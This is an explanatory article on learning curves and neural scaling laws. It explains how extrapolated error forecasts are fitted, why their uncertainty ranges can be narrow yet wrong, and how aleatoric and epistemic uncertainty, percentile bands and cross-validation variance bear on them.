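# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in predicted learning curves, and why a narrow prediction can still be wrong

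## Learning curves and how they are extended beyond the data

A learning curve is a graph of how well a machine-learning system performs against how much data or training it has had. The vertical axis usually shows error, measured as the share of new cases the system gets wrong or as a "loss", a number that grows as the system's predictions get worse. The error usually falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. People who must decide whether to pay for more data or computing often have only the early part of the curve, so they fit a formula to that part and use it to predict the error for larger amounts of data or training. Many also put a range around the forecast. This range can be very narrow and still miss the actual result because of how people measure and extend learning curves.

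### Examples, steps and scale

A sample-wise learning curve plots error against the number of training examples. For each point, a researcher draws a training set of a different size, trains the system on it from scratch, and tests it on examples it has not seen. An iteration-wise learning curve plots error against the number of training steps or epochs (full passes through the data) on a dataset of fixed size. The researcher tests the partly trained system along the way.

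Authors use different names for the two kinds of curve. In their review *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) reserve "learning curve" for the sample-wise kind and call the iteration-wise kind a "training curve". Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, call them observation and iteration curves. They explain that the difference matters because an iteration-wise curve shows how much a system can learn from repeated training on a fixed set of examples, whereas the set itself grows along a sample-wise curve. If training on 1,000 examples continues until performance stops improving, the end of that iteration-wise curve gives the point at 1,000 on the sample-wise curve. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, warns that a claim about the shape of a learning curve is meaningless unless its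 author specifies the horizontal axis.

A neural scaling law is the same kind of curve for neural networks. Its horizontal axis shows the amount of data, the size of the model (its number of adjustable weights) or the amount of computing. Zhao and Ren (2026) note in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that a curve for one of these resources either holds the others fixed or sets them to their best values for a given budget.

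A chart of AI scores against calendar dates differs from a learning curve because it tracks many systems over time, rather than one system as it gets more of a resource such as data. Epoch AI, a research organisation, plots its Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, against the release dates of models, and finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Each point is a different model, often from a different company, with its own design, data and budget.

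### The true curve and the measured curve

Two training runs on 500 examples each will rarely end with the same error, because the training sets contain different examples and many learning algorithms also start from random weights and shuffle their data. The value of the true curve at a given training set size is the mean error over every possible training set of that size and every random choice in training. For an iteration-wise curve, it is the same mean after a given number of steps.

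Nobody can compute the true curve, since that would take unlimited data and unlimited runs. Researchers have only a measured curve, a set of estimates from runs at a few sizes or steps, called anchors. For a sample-wise curve, they typically train on a random subset of the data, test on examples left out of it, repeat with other subsets and average the results. They tend to space the anchors by a constant factor, because going from 100 examples to 200 usually changes the error far more than going from 10,000 to 10,100. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025), a database of sample-wise curves on 265 datasets, starts at 16 examples and doubles the size every eight anchors, with 25 random splits of the data.

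Repeating a measurement takes more computation as training sets grow. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026) reports a learning curve in which each point averages 30 random subsamples, except at two and three million training cases, where there is only one. Those two unaveraged points are the closest to any larger dataset that a forecaster might ask about.

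The usual model of a measured result, which Mohr and van Rijn set out, is

y(s) = μ(s) + ε(s), where ε(s) has mean 0 and variance σ²(s).

Here s is the anchor, y(s) the result of one run there, μ(s) the height of the true curve, and ε(s) the noise. The variance depends on s because the scatter can differ from anchor to anchor. It is often wider at small sizes, where a few odd examples make up a large part of the training set. Most authors also assume that the noise follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Viering and Loog are wary of this because a loss is typically not negative, while a bell curve extends below zero.

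### Curve families and the inverse power law

A measured curve stops at its last anchor. Going further takes an assumption about shape, and forecasters normally make it by choosing a formula with a few adjustable numbers, its parameters. The curves that one formula can produce as its parameters vary make up a curve family. By far the most prominent is the inverse power law:

error = a × n^(−b) + c

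In this formula, n is the training size and c is the floor, the error that remains however much data the system gets. The error above the floor is called the excess; a sets its overall size and b sets how fast it shrinks as n grows. Suppose a is 2, b is 0.5 and c is 0.05. With 100 examples the error is 2/10 + 0.05, or 25%. With 400 it is 15%, and with 1,600 it is 10%. Every fourfold increase in data halves the excess. At n = 1, however, the formula gives an impossible error rate of 205%. Real curves tend to begin with a plateau, where the system does little better than guess, and the power law describes only what comes after it.

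The exponent b determines how much data it takes to reduce the excess. Halving the excess takes 2^(1/b) times as much data, which is 4 times when b is 0.5. Viering and Loog cite a large study of neural networks for translation, language, images and speech, in which the exponents ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. Halving the excess takes about 7 times as much data at 0.35 and about 20,000 times as much at 0.07.

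Some forecasters leave out the floor, which amounts to assuming that enough data or computing would drive the error to zero. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a power law without a floor, fitted to smaller language models, predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for a model with 12 billion weights (a nat is a unit of loss based on natural logarithms). Adding a floor cut the average forecast error from about 22% to 6% in one series of models, and from about 22% to 10% in another.

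Viering and Loog list 14 formulas for learning curves, including an exponential, in which each added example removes a fixed fraction of the excess error, and a logarithm, which keeps falling and eventually predicts a negative error. They find the power law with a floor a good candidate but not a universal rule, and some real curves rise or break in ways it cannot match. Mohr and van Rijn add that researchers have mostly chosen these formulas without a theory behind them.

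### Fitting, interpolation and extrapolation

Fitting means finding the member of the family that lies closest to the measured points. The standard method is least squares. For each anchor, take the gap between the measured error and the formula's value, square it, and add up the squares; then look for the a, b and c that make the total as small as possible:

minimise the sum over all anchors of (measured error − a × n^(−b) − c)²

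Squaring the gaps keeps those above and below the curve from cancelling out, and makes one large gap count for more than several small ones. If the floor is unknown, the best fit can't be calculated directly, so software starts from a guess and improves it step by step, most often with the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm. If there is no floor, taking logarithms turns the power law into a straight line, log(error) = log(a) − b × log(n), which can be fitted directly. This gives a somewhat different answer because gaps on a logarithmic scale count in proportion to the error, so a miss of one percentage point weighs more at an error of 5% than at 25%.

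Forecasters can also allow for noise that varies between training sizes. *SpiderNets* (2025), a study of networks that predict people's fear from aversive images, gives less weight to training sizes with noisier averages, so the noisier points at small sizes affect the fitted curve less.

A fitted curve has a value at every n. Reading it between anchors is interpolation, and reading it past the largest anchor is extrapolation. Extrapolation is much more fragile, as the example with errors of 25%, 15% and 10% at 100, 400 and 1,600 examples shows. Suppose noise shifts only the last measurement, by one percentage point up or down. Three points determine three parameters, so in each case the fitted curve passes exactly through all the measurements.

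| Measured error at 1,600 | Fitted exponent b | Fitted floor c | Curve at 800 | Curve at 25,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.37 | 0% | 11.6% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 0.50 | 5% | 12.1% | 6.3% |
| 11% | 0.66 | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.8% |

The three curves lie within a percentage point of each other at 800 examples, but at 25,600 the highest forecast is more than two and a half times the lowest. An extrapolated value has measurements on only one side, so it depends more on the formula than an interpolated value, which is constrained by measurements on both sides.

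A close fit to the anchors is weak evidence that a forecast is accurate. Mohr and van Rijn distinguish the best-fitting family of curves, which follows the existing points most closely, from the best-predictive family, which predicts performance at large training sizes most accurately when fitted to small ones. The two may differ. The obvious check is to leave some anchors out of the fit and see how well the curve predicts them.

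Some extrapolations have passed hard versions of this check. Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, fitted a scaling law to small networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles from collisions in physics experiments. They then trained five larger networks, with up to 113 times the computing of the largest run in the fit, and the worst forecast was off by 0.66%. This is a good result, but a little less striking than it sounds, because the loss fell by only about 3.5% across the five networks. Their data also didn't determine the floor, since values from 0 to about 0.2 fitted almost equally well. According to *About Delphi*, the Marin team registered in advance a forecast for a language model with 25 billion weights and came within 0.2% of its final loss, using 300 times less computing than the run itself.

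Evidence from the wider literature is less encouraging. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey which found that scaling-law estimates are hard to reproduce and are unreliable when built from small models. Yan and colleagues note that using fitted formulas to choose between algorithms often works no better than picking the algorithm that was ahead at the last anchor.

### What the forecasts are for

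One use of an extended learning curve is deciding how much data to buy. Frey and Fisher (1999), in *Modeling decision tree performance with the power law*, proposed extending the curve to estimate how many examples a target error rate requires and whether collecting more is worth the cost. In medicine, where labelling takes up experts' time, *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) fits power laws to small sets of labelled chest X-rays and finds that the slope at around 50 images correlates strongly with final performance. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), however, describes the accuracy of such extrapolation as variable.

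Forecasts of iteration-wise curves help people stop poor runs early. A team trying dozens of settings can drop those that look likely to finish behind the best one so far. In a worked example from *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a language model forecast the rest of a training run from its first 20%. Its forecasts of the loss were off by 0.045 on average, compared with 1.24 for assuming the loss would stay where it was.

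The most money is at stake when someone commits to a large training run. In the early 1990s, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves*, had trained a new network for reading handwritten digits on 12,000 images and had to decide whether to spend three weeks training it on all 60,000. They fitted a power law with a floor to the training and test errors at three anchors. The fitted curve predicted that the network trained on the full set would have less than half the error of their old network. They trained it on the full set, and the result agreed well with the forecast. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), scaling laws now inform major investment decisions by developers and investors, although they are regularities in past data and may break down at untried scales.

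A single predicted number was good enough for Cortes and colleagues, because even a sizeable miss would have left the new network ahead. Many decisions have less room for error. Suppose a company with 1,600 labelled examples can buy 24,000 more, and the purchase pays only if the error drops below 7%. The forecast of 6.3% in the middle row of the table favours buying. If the last measurement had been one percentage point higher, the forecast would have been 8.8%, which favours not buying. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) consider a lone estimate too risky for decisions about further spending in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. They point out that a flat stretch at the end of the measurements can mean either that the curve has reached its floor or that a steep drop is still to come.

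A range around the forecast can account for the scatter of individual results (aleatoric uncertainty), ignorance of where the true curve lies (epistemic uncertainty), or both. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) recommends stating uncertainty because it separates confident forecasts from cases where more training may be worthwhile before deciding. Instead of deciding now, the company in the example could label another 1,600 examples and measure the error at 3,200, where the three curves predict 7.0%, 8.5% and 10.0%.

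## Noise and lack of knowledge: the two kinds of uncertainty

The company that might buy 24,000 more labelled examples cannot be sure of its future error, for two reasons. It has measured the curve only up to 1,600 examples, so it does not know where the true curve lies at 25,600. This uncertainty from lack of knowledge is called epistemic, from the Greek word for knowledge. Even if the company knew the true curve exactly, the error of the one network it trains could fall above or below it by chance. That kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric, from the Latin word for dice.

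In the model y(s) = μ(s) + ε(s), aleatoric uncertainty at an anchor is the spread of the noise ε(s), usually stated as its standard deviation σ(s). Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the true curve, μ(s). Mohr and van Rijn point out that epistemic uncertainty at an anchor tends to zero as the number of runs there grows, whereas the noise remains. They knew of no forecasting method that explicitly separated the two, although some methods measured one and some the other. Readers may therefore have to work out for themselves which kind a band around a forecast represents.

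### One anchor, many runs

Suppose error rates at one anchor follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, or two percentage points. The middle half of the results then lies in an interquartile range about 1.35 × 0.02 = 0.027 wide. More runs give a better estimate of that width but don't make the range narrower.

The average of several runs varies less than a single run, because high and low results partly cancel. With n independent runs, the average has a standard deviation of 0.02/√n. A bell curve has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so the 95% confidence interval for the mean is the average plus or minus 1.96 × 0.02/√n. This assumes the 0.02 is known. If the researcher has to estimate it from a handful of runs, the interval must be wider. A 95% range for the next run must allow for the noise in that run as well as the error in the average, so it is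 the average plus or minus 1.96 × 0.02 × √(1 + 1/n).

| Runs at the anchor | Width of the interquartile range | 95% interval for the mean | 95% interval for the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.027 | ±0.020 | ±0.044 |
| 25 | 0.027 | ±0.008 | ±0.040 |
| 100 | 0.027 | ±0.004 | ±0.039 |

The last two columns give ranges for different quantities. A research group comparing two training methods wants to know each method's average performance, so it needs the interval for the mean. The company will train one network and gains only if that network's error is below 7%, so it needs the interval for the next run.

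Coverage is the share of cases in which a range contains the value it was meant to contain. If a researcher repeated the experiment many times with fresh runs, about 95% of the 95% intervals for the mean should contain μ(s). One hit or miss is little evidence about the method. Coverage drops when someone uses a range for the wrong target. With 4 runs, the 95% interval for the mean would contain the next individual result about 62% of the time. With 100 runs it would do so only about 15% of the time, because the interval narrows as runs are added while individual results scatter as widely as before.

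A method can also have good average coverage but poor coverage where it matters most. Suppose half of its ranges are for sizes close to the last anchor and always contain the result, while the other half are for distant sizes and contain it 90% of the time. Overall coverage is 95%, but someone who needs only distant forecasts will see 10% of the ranges miss, twice the overall rate.

### Three questions about a forecast

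Mohr and van Rijn separate three things that a forecaster can be unsure about: how far the predicted performance is from the true value at some anchor, whether the fitted parameters are the best ones within the chosen curve family, and whether the family itself is appropriate. A simple sum connects them. Let f̂(s) be the fitted curve and μ(s) the true curve. Let f\*(s) be the curve in the family that the fit would settle on after unlimited runs at the same anchors. Then

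f̂(s) − μ(s) = [f̂(s) − f\*(s)] + [f\*(s) − μ(s)]

The left side is the forecast's total error. The first bracket is the error from imperfect parameters, and the second is the error from the family. Suppose the true error at 25,600 examples is 8.0%, the best available power law gives 6.3%, and the power law fitted to noisy measurements gives 5.5%. The forecast is then 2.5 percentage points too low, 0.8 from the parameters and 1.7 from the family. If noise had pushed the fitted curve up to 8.0%, the forecast would have been right by luck.

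Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the first bracket, and family uncertainty is uncertainty about the second. Machine learning researchers in general make the same division, often calling the gap between the learned model and the best model of its type "approximation uncertainty", and the gap between that best model and the best possible predictor "model uncertainty". The terms are easy to confuse, because Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, use "approximation error" for the second gap, which comes from the type of model (here, the family).

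In machine learning generally, many people ignore the second gap because a large neural network can approximate almost any function. Learning-curve forecasters can't use that argument for an inverse power law, which has three parameters and can produce only one kind of shape.

More runs at the same anchors shrink the first bracket and leave the second unchanged. This is a problem for a popular definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the definition conflicts with the standard way of measuring epistemic uncertainty. The proof uses an invented problem with two types of input. All the training data are of type 0, and their labels are coin flips. Every input of type 1 has the same label, set in advance by a single hidden coin flip. The uncertainty about that label is lack of knowledge,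 since one example of type 1 would remove it, but no number of type 0 examples would.

Young therefore distinguishes between uncertainty that more data of the same kind would remove and uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would remove. Extrapolated learning curves have both. More runs at 100, 400 and 1,600 examples improve the forecast at 25,600 only by refining the fit of the assumed formula. A run at 3,200 provides evidence about a part of the curve that nobody has measured.

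The hardest of the three questions is whether the family of curves is right, and Mohr and van Rijn were not aware of any method that addressed it explicitly. They see only one way to rule a family out, which is to measure performance at the anchors so precisely that the averages can be treated as the true values, then verify that no curve in the family passes through all of them. Some researchers avoid the question by choosing a family so large that it should contain almost any curve.

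### Adding the two kinds together

Forecasters often express the total uncertainty about the next result as a variance, the square of a standard deviation. Let θ stand for the parameters a, b and c of the power law, and suppose the forecaster has given a probability to each plausible value of θ. For a given θ, the formula puts the mean result at some training size at m(θ), and individual results scatter around it with variance v(θ). Let m̄ be the average of m(θ) over the plausible parameters. The distance from m̄ to the next result Y is then the sum of two steps:

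Y − m̄ = [Y − m(θ)] + [m(θ) − m̄]

Squaring this gives the square of each step plus twice their product. For any fixed θ, the second step is a constant and the first averages zero, because it is only noise, so the product also averages zero. Averaging the two squares that remain gives the law of total variance:

variance of Y = average of v(θ) + variance of m(θ)

People interpret the first term, the average noise variance, as the aleatoric part, and the second, the variance of the mean across plausible parameters, as the epistemic part. Jiménez and colleagues describe this as the most common decomposition for numerical predictions.

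Suppose the middle of the three power laws in the earlier table has a probability of one half and the others one quarter each, and the noise has a standard deviation of one percentage point, so its variance is 1. At 800 examples the three curves nearly agree, and the variance of their means is only 0.1, so noise accounts for about 90% of the total variance. At 25,600 examples the curves give 3.2%, 6.3% and 8.8%. The variance of their means is then 3.8, and lack of knowledge accounts for almost 80% of the total.

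Both uncertainty terms are calculated only from inverse power laws, since every θ stands for one. The epistemic term therefore measures how much the plausible power laws differ from one another. If the true curve departs from all of them beyond the last anchor, neither term includes the gap.

Error from a poor fit at the anchors can be counted as noise. Suppose the fitted curve misses the true mean at an anchor by two percentage points and the noise has a standard deviation of one point. The squared distances from the results to the curve then average 2² + 1² = 5, so software that estimates noise from those distances will give a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, more than twice the true value.

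Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this effect with ten neural networks trained on simulated data from different random starting weights. In one region, the data had hardly any noise but the pattern was hard to learn, and the networks' predictions were systematically wrong. The estimated noise was too high, and the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low because the networks agreed with one another. A learning-curve forecaster who can repeat training runs can avoid this problem by estimating the noise from the scatter among runs at a single anchor, which doesn't require a fitted curve.

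Even with the right family, forecasts can still be wrong on average. In the earlier table, shifting the last measurement up and down by equal amounts gave forecasts that average 6.0%, below the 6.3% forecast without noise. Jiménez and colleagues call this kind of systematic gap "estimation bias", and the law of total variance leaves it out too.

### What counts as noise

Noise is the variation between runs, so its size depends on what the researcher allows to vary. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier and colleagues, 2021) measured several sources separately, including the sample of training data, the starting weights and the order of the examples. Resampling the data caused the most variation, and the choice of hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) also caused a sizeable amount. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine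 Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses separate random seeds (the numbers that start a computer's random choices) for splitting the data and for training the model, so that one can stay fixed while the other changes.

Holding a source of variation fixed can produce a narrow interval around the wrong value. If three quarters of the variance at the anchor with a standard deviation of 0.02 comes from the choice of training examples and one quarter from the training seed, a researcher who trains 100 times on the same 1,600 examples, changing only the seed, will see a standard deviation of 0.01 and compute a 95% interval of about ±0.002. That interval is for the mean on this one training set, but the true curve averages over all training sets and will typically differ from that mean by about 0.017. This risk is greatest at the largest anchor, where each training set uses nearly all the available data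 and any two sets are almost the same.

The test set also adds uncertainty. If a network's real error rate is 10%, its measured error rate on 1,000 random test examples has a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. When every run uses the same test set, the runs share part of this sampling error, so averaging more of them does not remove that part. A larger test set would reduce it.

Researchers can also label the same variation differently. Jiménez and colleagues count variation between training seeds as epistemic, while in a learning curve it is aleatoric. They want to know how far one trained network's predictions are from the truth, so they treat the effect of unlucky starting weights as a defect in that network's knowledge. A learning-curve forecaster wants to know how well a training procedure performs, and unlucky starts are part of that procedure. Training five networks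 and keeping the best is a different procedure, with its own true curve and usually less scatter. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber et al., 2023) argues more generally that whether uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge.

For very large models, the noise is hard to measure in practice. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) note in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that scaling plots usually show a single run at each size, because training large models from many seeds costs too much. A single result gives only the sum of μ(s) and ε(s), so it doesn't show how much is noise. A forecaster can assume that the noise in small models carries over to large ones, or can fit a second curve to the noise and extend that too. Either way, the forecaster's lack of knowledge now includes the size of the noise.

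Results can also fall into two clusters, which the mean and standard deviation describe poorly. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on longer sums than any in training. At many model sizes, some runs did well, others failed, and few fell in between. As the models grew, the most common result jumped abruptly, while the mean rose more gradually because the share of successful runs grew steadily.

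They found the same pattern in a language model with half a billion weights. They made 80 copies, randomised the last layers of each and trained them further on data that was 10% multiple-choice exam questions. One group of copies ended near 0% accuracy because they had not learned the answer format, and the other reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. The copies still fell into two groups when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so marking answers as simply right or wrong did not cause the split.

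Suppose that half of all runs end with an error of 5% and half with 45%. The true curve is at 25%, although no run ends there. After 100 runs, the 95% interval for the mean is about 21% to 29%. This interval is sound for the mean but contains no individual result. The law of total variance still holds, because it doesn't require a bell curve, but someone about to train one model would learn more from the probability of success and the typical error in each cluster.

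### Several quantities under one word

Some researchers think the two terms do more harm than good. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue that people use each term for several different quantities. "Aleatoric" can refer to the spread in the training data, the spread in the evaluation data, the average spread that a model predicts given its current parameters, or the uncertainty that would remain in its predictions after unlimited data. "Epistemic" can refer to uncertainty about the parameters, the information that one more observation should give about them, or the total amount by which unlimited data would reduce predictive uncertainty. These quantities generally differ, though they coincide in special cases.

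Fitted learning curves show that a wide range of parameters need not mean a wide range of forecasts. The three power laws in the earlier table have very different exponents and floors, yet they nearly agree at 800 examples. The first term in the law of total variance has a similar weakness, because it estimates the noise from the current model and data and may be far from the real noise. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested standard estimates of this kind on simple models for which they could compute the exact answer, and found large errors when data were scarce.

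Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from the decision and the loss that a bad decision would cause. Uncertainty is then the loss a person should expect from the best available action, given current beliefs. If the task is to name a single number and the loss is the squared error, this is the variance. The reducible part is the amount by which a specific plan for collecting data should lower the expected loss. For the company, one such plan is to label another 1,600 examples before deciding. To calculate the benefit, it would have to simulate the new results from its current model, so a wrong curve family would distort the answer. The researchers therefore insist on checking predictions against outside data, because a model's own uncertainty can't show whether the model is reliable.

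Researchers still disagree about the distinction. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) also finds that popular definitions of the two terms contradict each other. According to *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026), Sale and colleagues defend the distinction and blame its apparent failures on particular mathematical frameworks. Alamri and colleagues instead derive many of the competing measures from two choices, the model and the loss function.

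The criticism applies less to learning curves than to predictions about a single case, such as one patient or one image, which most of these papers study. A single case often has only one recorded outcome, so nobody can observe the noise by repeating it. With a learning curve, a researcher can usually repeat the training run at an anchor, at least for small models, and see the average settle while the scatter remains. The two kinds of uncertainty then have a definite meaning, provided the researcher states what varied between runs and whether a range is for the mean or for the result of the next run.

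The two kinds of uncertainty also call for different actions. In the example, most of the variance at 25,600 examples came from differences between the curves, so the company could narrow its range by measuring the error at 3,200. If most of the variance had come from noise, that measurement would have helped little, and the company would have done better to budget for training several networks and keeping the best.

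## Interquartile ranges: the spread of individual results

To forecast the spread of individual results, a researcher can record their mean and their 25th and 75th percentiles at each anchor, fit a curve to each statistic, and extend all three curves to a larger training size. The gap between the two percentile curves at that size is the predicted interquartile range. Mohr and van Rijn describe fitting separate curves to the lower and upper values as the typical way to predict a range.

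*Estimating Dataset Size Requirements for Classifying DNA Microarray Data* (Mukherjee, Tamayo and colleagues, 2003) applied this idea to cancer research. A DNA microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample. Samples were expensive, so the researchers wanted to know whether collecting more would improve a classifier enough to justify the cost.

### From random splits to three curves

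Their method has four steps:

1. Choose about ten training sizes, from 10 samples up to 10 fewer than the whole dataset.
2. At each size, split the dataset at random 50 times into a training set of that size and a test set of all the other samples. Train a classifier on each training set and record its error rate on the test set.
3. Drop the sizes at which the classifier is not clearly better than chance. To find them, shuffle the labels of each training set at least 50 times and train a new classifier after each shuffle. Shuffling breaks any real link between genes and labels, so these classifiers show what luck alone can achieve. Keep a size only if fewer than 5% of them have a lower error than the average of the real classifiers.
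4. At each remaining size, take the mean, the 25th percentile and the 75th percentile of the 50 error rates. Fit a separate inverse power law to each of the three series by least squares.

The third step, a permutation test, removes the early plateau, which a power law can't describe.

Their largest dataset had 180 tumour samples and 100 samples of normal tissue. Using training sizes from 30 to 210, they obtained these curves:

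25th percentile = 1.89 × n^(−0.63) + 0.0032

mean = 1.42 × n^(−0.52) + 0.0098

75th percentile = 1.17 × n^(−0.43)

For 400 samples, n^(−0.52) is about 0.044, so the mean curve gives 1.42 × 0.044 + 0.0098, or 7.3%. The quartile curves give 4.7% and 8.9%. The researchers summarised this as 7.3% plus or minus 2.6%, although the upper quartile is only 1.6 percentage points above the mean.

Even if all three curves are right, half of the classifiers trained on 400 samples should have error rates outside the band from 4.7% to 8.9%. Readers used to 95% ranges can easily overestimate how many results such a band covers. If the results follow a bell curve, a 95% range is about 2.9 times as wide as the interquartile range, or about 12 percentage points here instead of 4.2.

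Percentile curves are useful when one bad result would do serious harm. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes an "assurance" rule, which selects the smallest dataset that gives, for example, 80% of models the target performance. The weaker, mean-based rule requires only the average to reach the target. On the tumour curves, the average error falls to 8.9% at about 260 samples, but a team that wants a 75% chance of doing at least that well needs 400.

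### Results on eight datasets

Mukherjee and colleagues compared the mean curve with the error they observed when they trained on every sample but one and tested on the sample left out, repeating this for each sample in turn. The last column of the table shows where the observed error lies relative to their quartile curves at the size of each dataset.

| Problem | Forecast error | Observed error | Observed error and quartile band |
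|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour or normal tissue | 8.6% | 7.0% | Inside |
| Type of leukaemia | 5.6% | 0.0% | Below |
| Colon cancer or normal tissue | 15.2% | 16.3% | Inside |
| Ovarian cancer or normal tissue | 4.8% | 5.6% | Inside |
| Type of lymphoma | 4.7% | 4% | Inside |
| Brain cancer, treatment outcome | 29.6% | 22% | Below |
| Lymphoma, treatment outcome | 29.5% | 23% | Below |
| Breast cancer, treatment outcome | 36.3% | 30% | At the lower edge |

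The band is expected to contain half of the results from single splits. The observed errors are averages over every sample in a dataset, so they should scatter less, and a correct band should contain more than half of them. Only four of the eight are clearly inside the band. The other four are all at or below its bottom edge, which suggests that the curves were too high in those cases.

The forecasts were worst for the three treatment-outcome problems, at 6 to 8 points too high. In these datasets the classifier did not clearly beat chance until it had 45, 50 and 65 training samples, and the largest training sets in the fits had 40, 40 and 70. The permutation test would have removed almost all the data points. The researchers acknowledged that their method did not strictly apply here and called the fits exploratory.

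The check was also a short extrapolation, from 210 training samples to 279 in the tumour dataset. Nobody tested the forecast for 400 samples. Beleites, Neugebauer and colleagues point out in *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models* (2012) that most of these datasets, with 53 to 78 patients, were too small to check the extrapolated predictions.

### Uncertainty in the fitted curves

The band shows the predicted scatter of results, but the curves that form its edges are uncertain, partly because they are fitted to estimated percentiles at each anchor. With 50 independent results, a 95% confidence interval for the true 25th percentile runs from the 7th-lowest result to the 19th-lowest. According to *Beyond Point Estimates* (2025), 15 to 25 training runs are enough for informative intervals around percentiles between about the 10th and the 90th. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted their curves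 without accounting for the uncertainty in the estimated percentiles.

Extrapolation then magnifies the errors. Laber, Shedden and Yang (2012), in *An imputation method for estimating the learning curve in classification problems*, tested the mean curve in simulations where the true error was known. They generated 1,000 datasets of 50 cases, fitted a power law to each using subsamples, and extended it to 200 cases. In one of their eight set-ups, the true error at 200 cases was 15.8%, while the forecasts averaged 13.3% with a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points. The quartile band from any one dataset would not have shown this variation.

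The average forecast at 200 cases was too low in all eight set-ups. Laber and colleagues suggest that the power law may have had the wrong shape, but they also blame the rules of the fit, which don't allow a rising curve and set almost no limit on how steeply a curve can fall. The fitted curve is flat when noise makes the measured error rise with training size, but too steep when noise exaggerates the improvement, so the two mistakes don't cancel. In the same set-up, the predicted gain from going from 50 to 200 cases averaged 7.4 points, almost twice the true gain of 3.9, so someone deciding whether to buy data would have been too optimistic on average.

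The tumour dataset, with 280 samples, should give steadier curves than a dataset of 50, but its mean curve still depended on the anchors, the training sizes used for fitting. The curve was higher when Mukherjee and colleagues fitted only the four smallest sizes than when they used all nine. Figueroa and colleagues later put a confidence interval around the mean curve instead of a quartile band.

Fitting the three curves separately can also make them inconsistent with one another. For leukaemia, the curve for the 25th percentile is 39.8 × n^(−2.3) + 0.006, which gives 20.5% at 10 samples, while the mean curve gives 18.2%. The 25th percentile can be above the mean only if a few results are extremely low. Here the best quarter of the classifiers would need an average error of about 11% or less, while all the others had at least 20.5%. The ovarian cancer curves have the same problem at 10 samples,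 where the 25th percentile is about 18.6% and the mean is about 15%. Both fits included results at 10 samples, so the inconsistency appears even without extrapolation.

The tumour curves become impossible at large n, where the 75th percentile approaches zero and the 25th approaches 0.3%, so the upper quartile would eventually fall below the lower one. This would happen only at hundreds of thousands of samples, far more than anyone would collect, but it shows that the three floors are not reliable estimates. A forecaster can prevent such crossings by fitting one curve and a gap that must stay positive.

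We also have less reason to expect a power law for percentiles than for the mean. Mukherjee and colleagues' theoretical arguments for the formula concern the average error, but a percentile depends on both the average and the spread. If these shrink at different rates, the percentile generally follows a sum of two power laws, which a single power law can only approximate.

### Overlapping splits and small test sets

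The scatter among random splits of one dataset is also an imperfect guide to the scatter among new datasets. Two training sets of 210 drawn from the same 280 tumour samples share about 158 samples on average, and two test sets of 70 share about 18. Mukherjee and colleagues proved that the variance of results from such a procedure is in general too small. They used quartiles because they believed quartiles did not have this problem.

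The proof for quartiles is not convincing, because it treats the distribution of an average as if it were the average of the separate distributions. The two can differ greatly. For example, the share of heads in ten coin flips is usually near one half, while the share in a single flip is always zero or one. If overlap makes results cluster too closely, it will normally narrow their interquartile range as well.

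Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, worked out the size of the effect on the variance. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two splits. The variance that a researcher sees among the splits is then, on average,

observed variance = (1 − ρ) × true variance of a single result

The correlation ρ is hard to estimate, so the share of the data in the test set is used in its place. This would be correct if the error on a test case did not depend on which examples were in the training set. With 70 test samples out of 280, ρ is 0.25, and the observed standard deviation is about 87% of the true one.

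*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) divides the variance of an error estimate into a part due to the sample of data and a part due to the random splitting. Even five thousand splits of the 280 tumour samples would measure only the part due to splitting, so they would not show how much the results would change with a different 280 samples.

The same problem affects intervals for the mean. In cross-validation, researchers divide the data into several parts and test on each part in turn after training on the others. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, explain that each data point is used for both training and testing, so the results are correlated and the usual variance estimate is too small. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) reports that, across 5,457 combinations of algorithm and dataset, standard 95% intervals from five-part cross-validation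 contained the true value only about 55% of the time.

Sampling error from the test set is much larger here than in the earlier example with 1,000 test cases, where it was only about 0.9 percentage points. If a classifier's true error rate is p, its measured error on n independent test cases has variance p(1 − p)/n. At 210 training samples, the mean curve for the tumour data gives an error of 9.8%, and 70 samples remain for testing. The standard deviation from testing alone is √(0.098 × 0.902 / 70), or about 3.6 points. Under the bell-curve approximation, the interquartile range is 1.35 times the standard deviation, or about 4.8 points. The fitted quartile curves are 4.9 points apart at 210 training samples.

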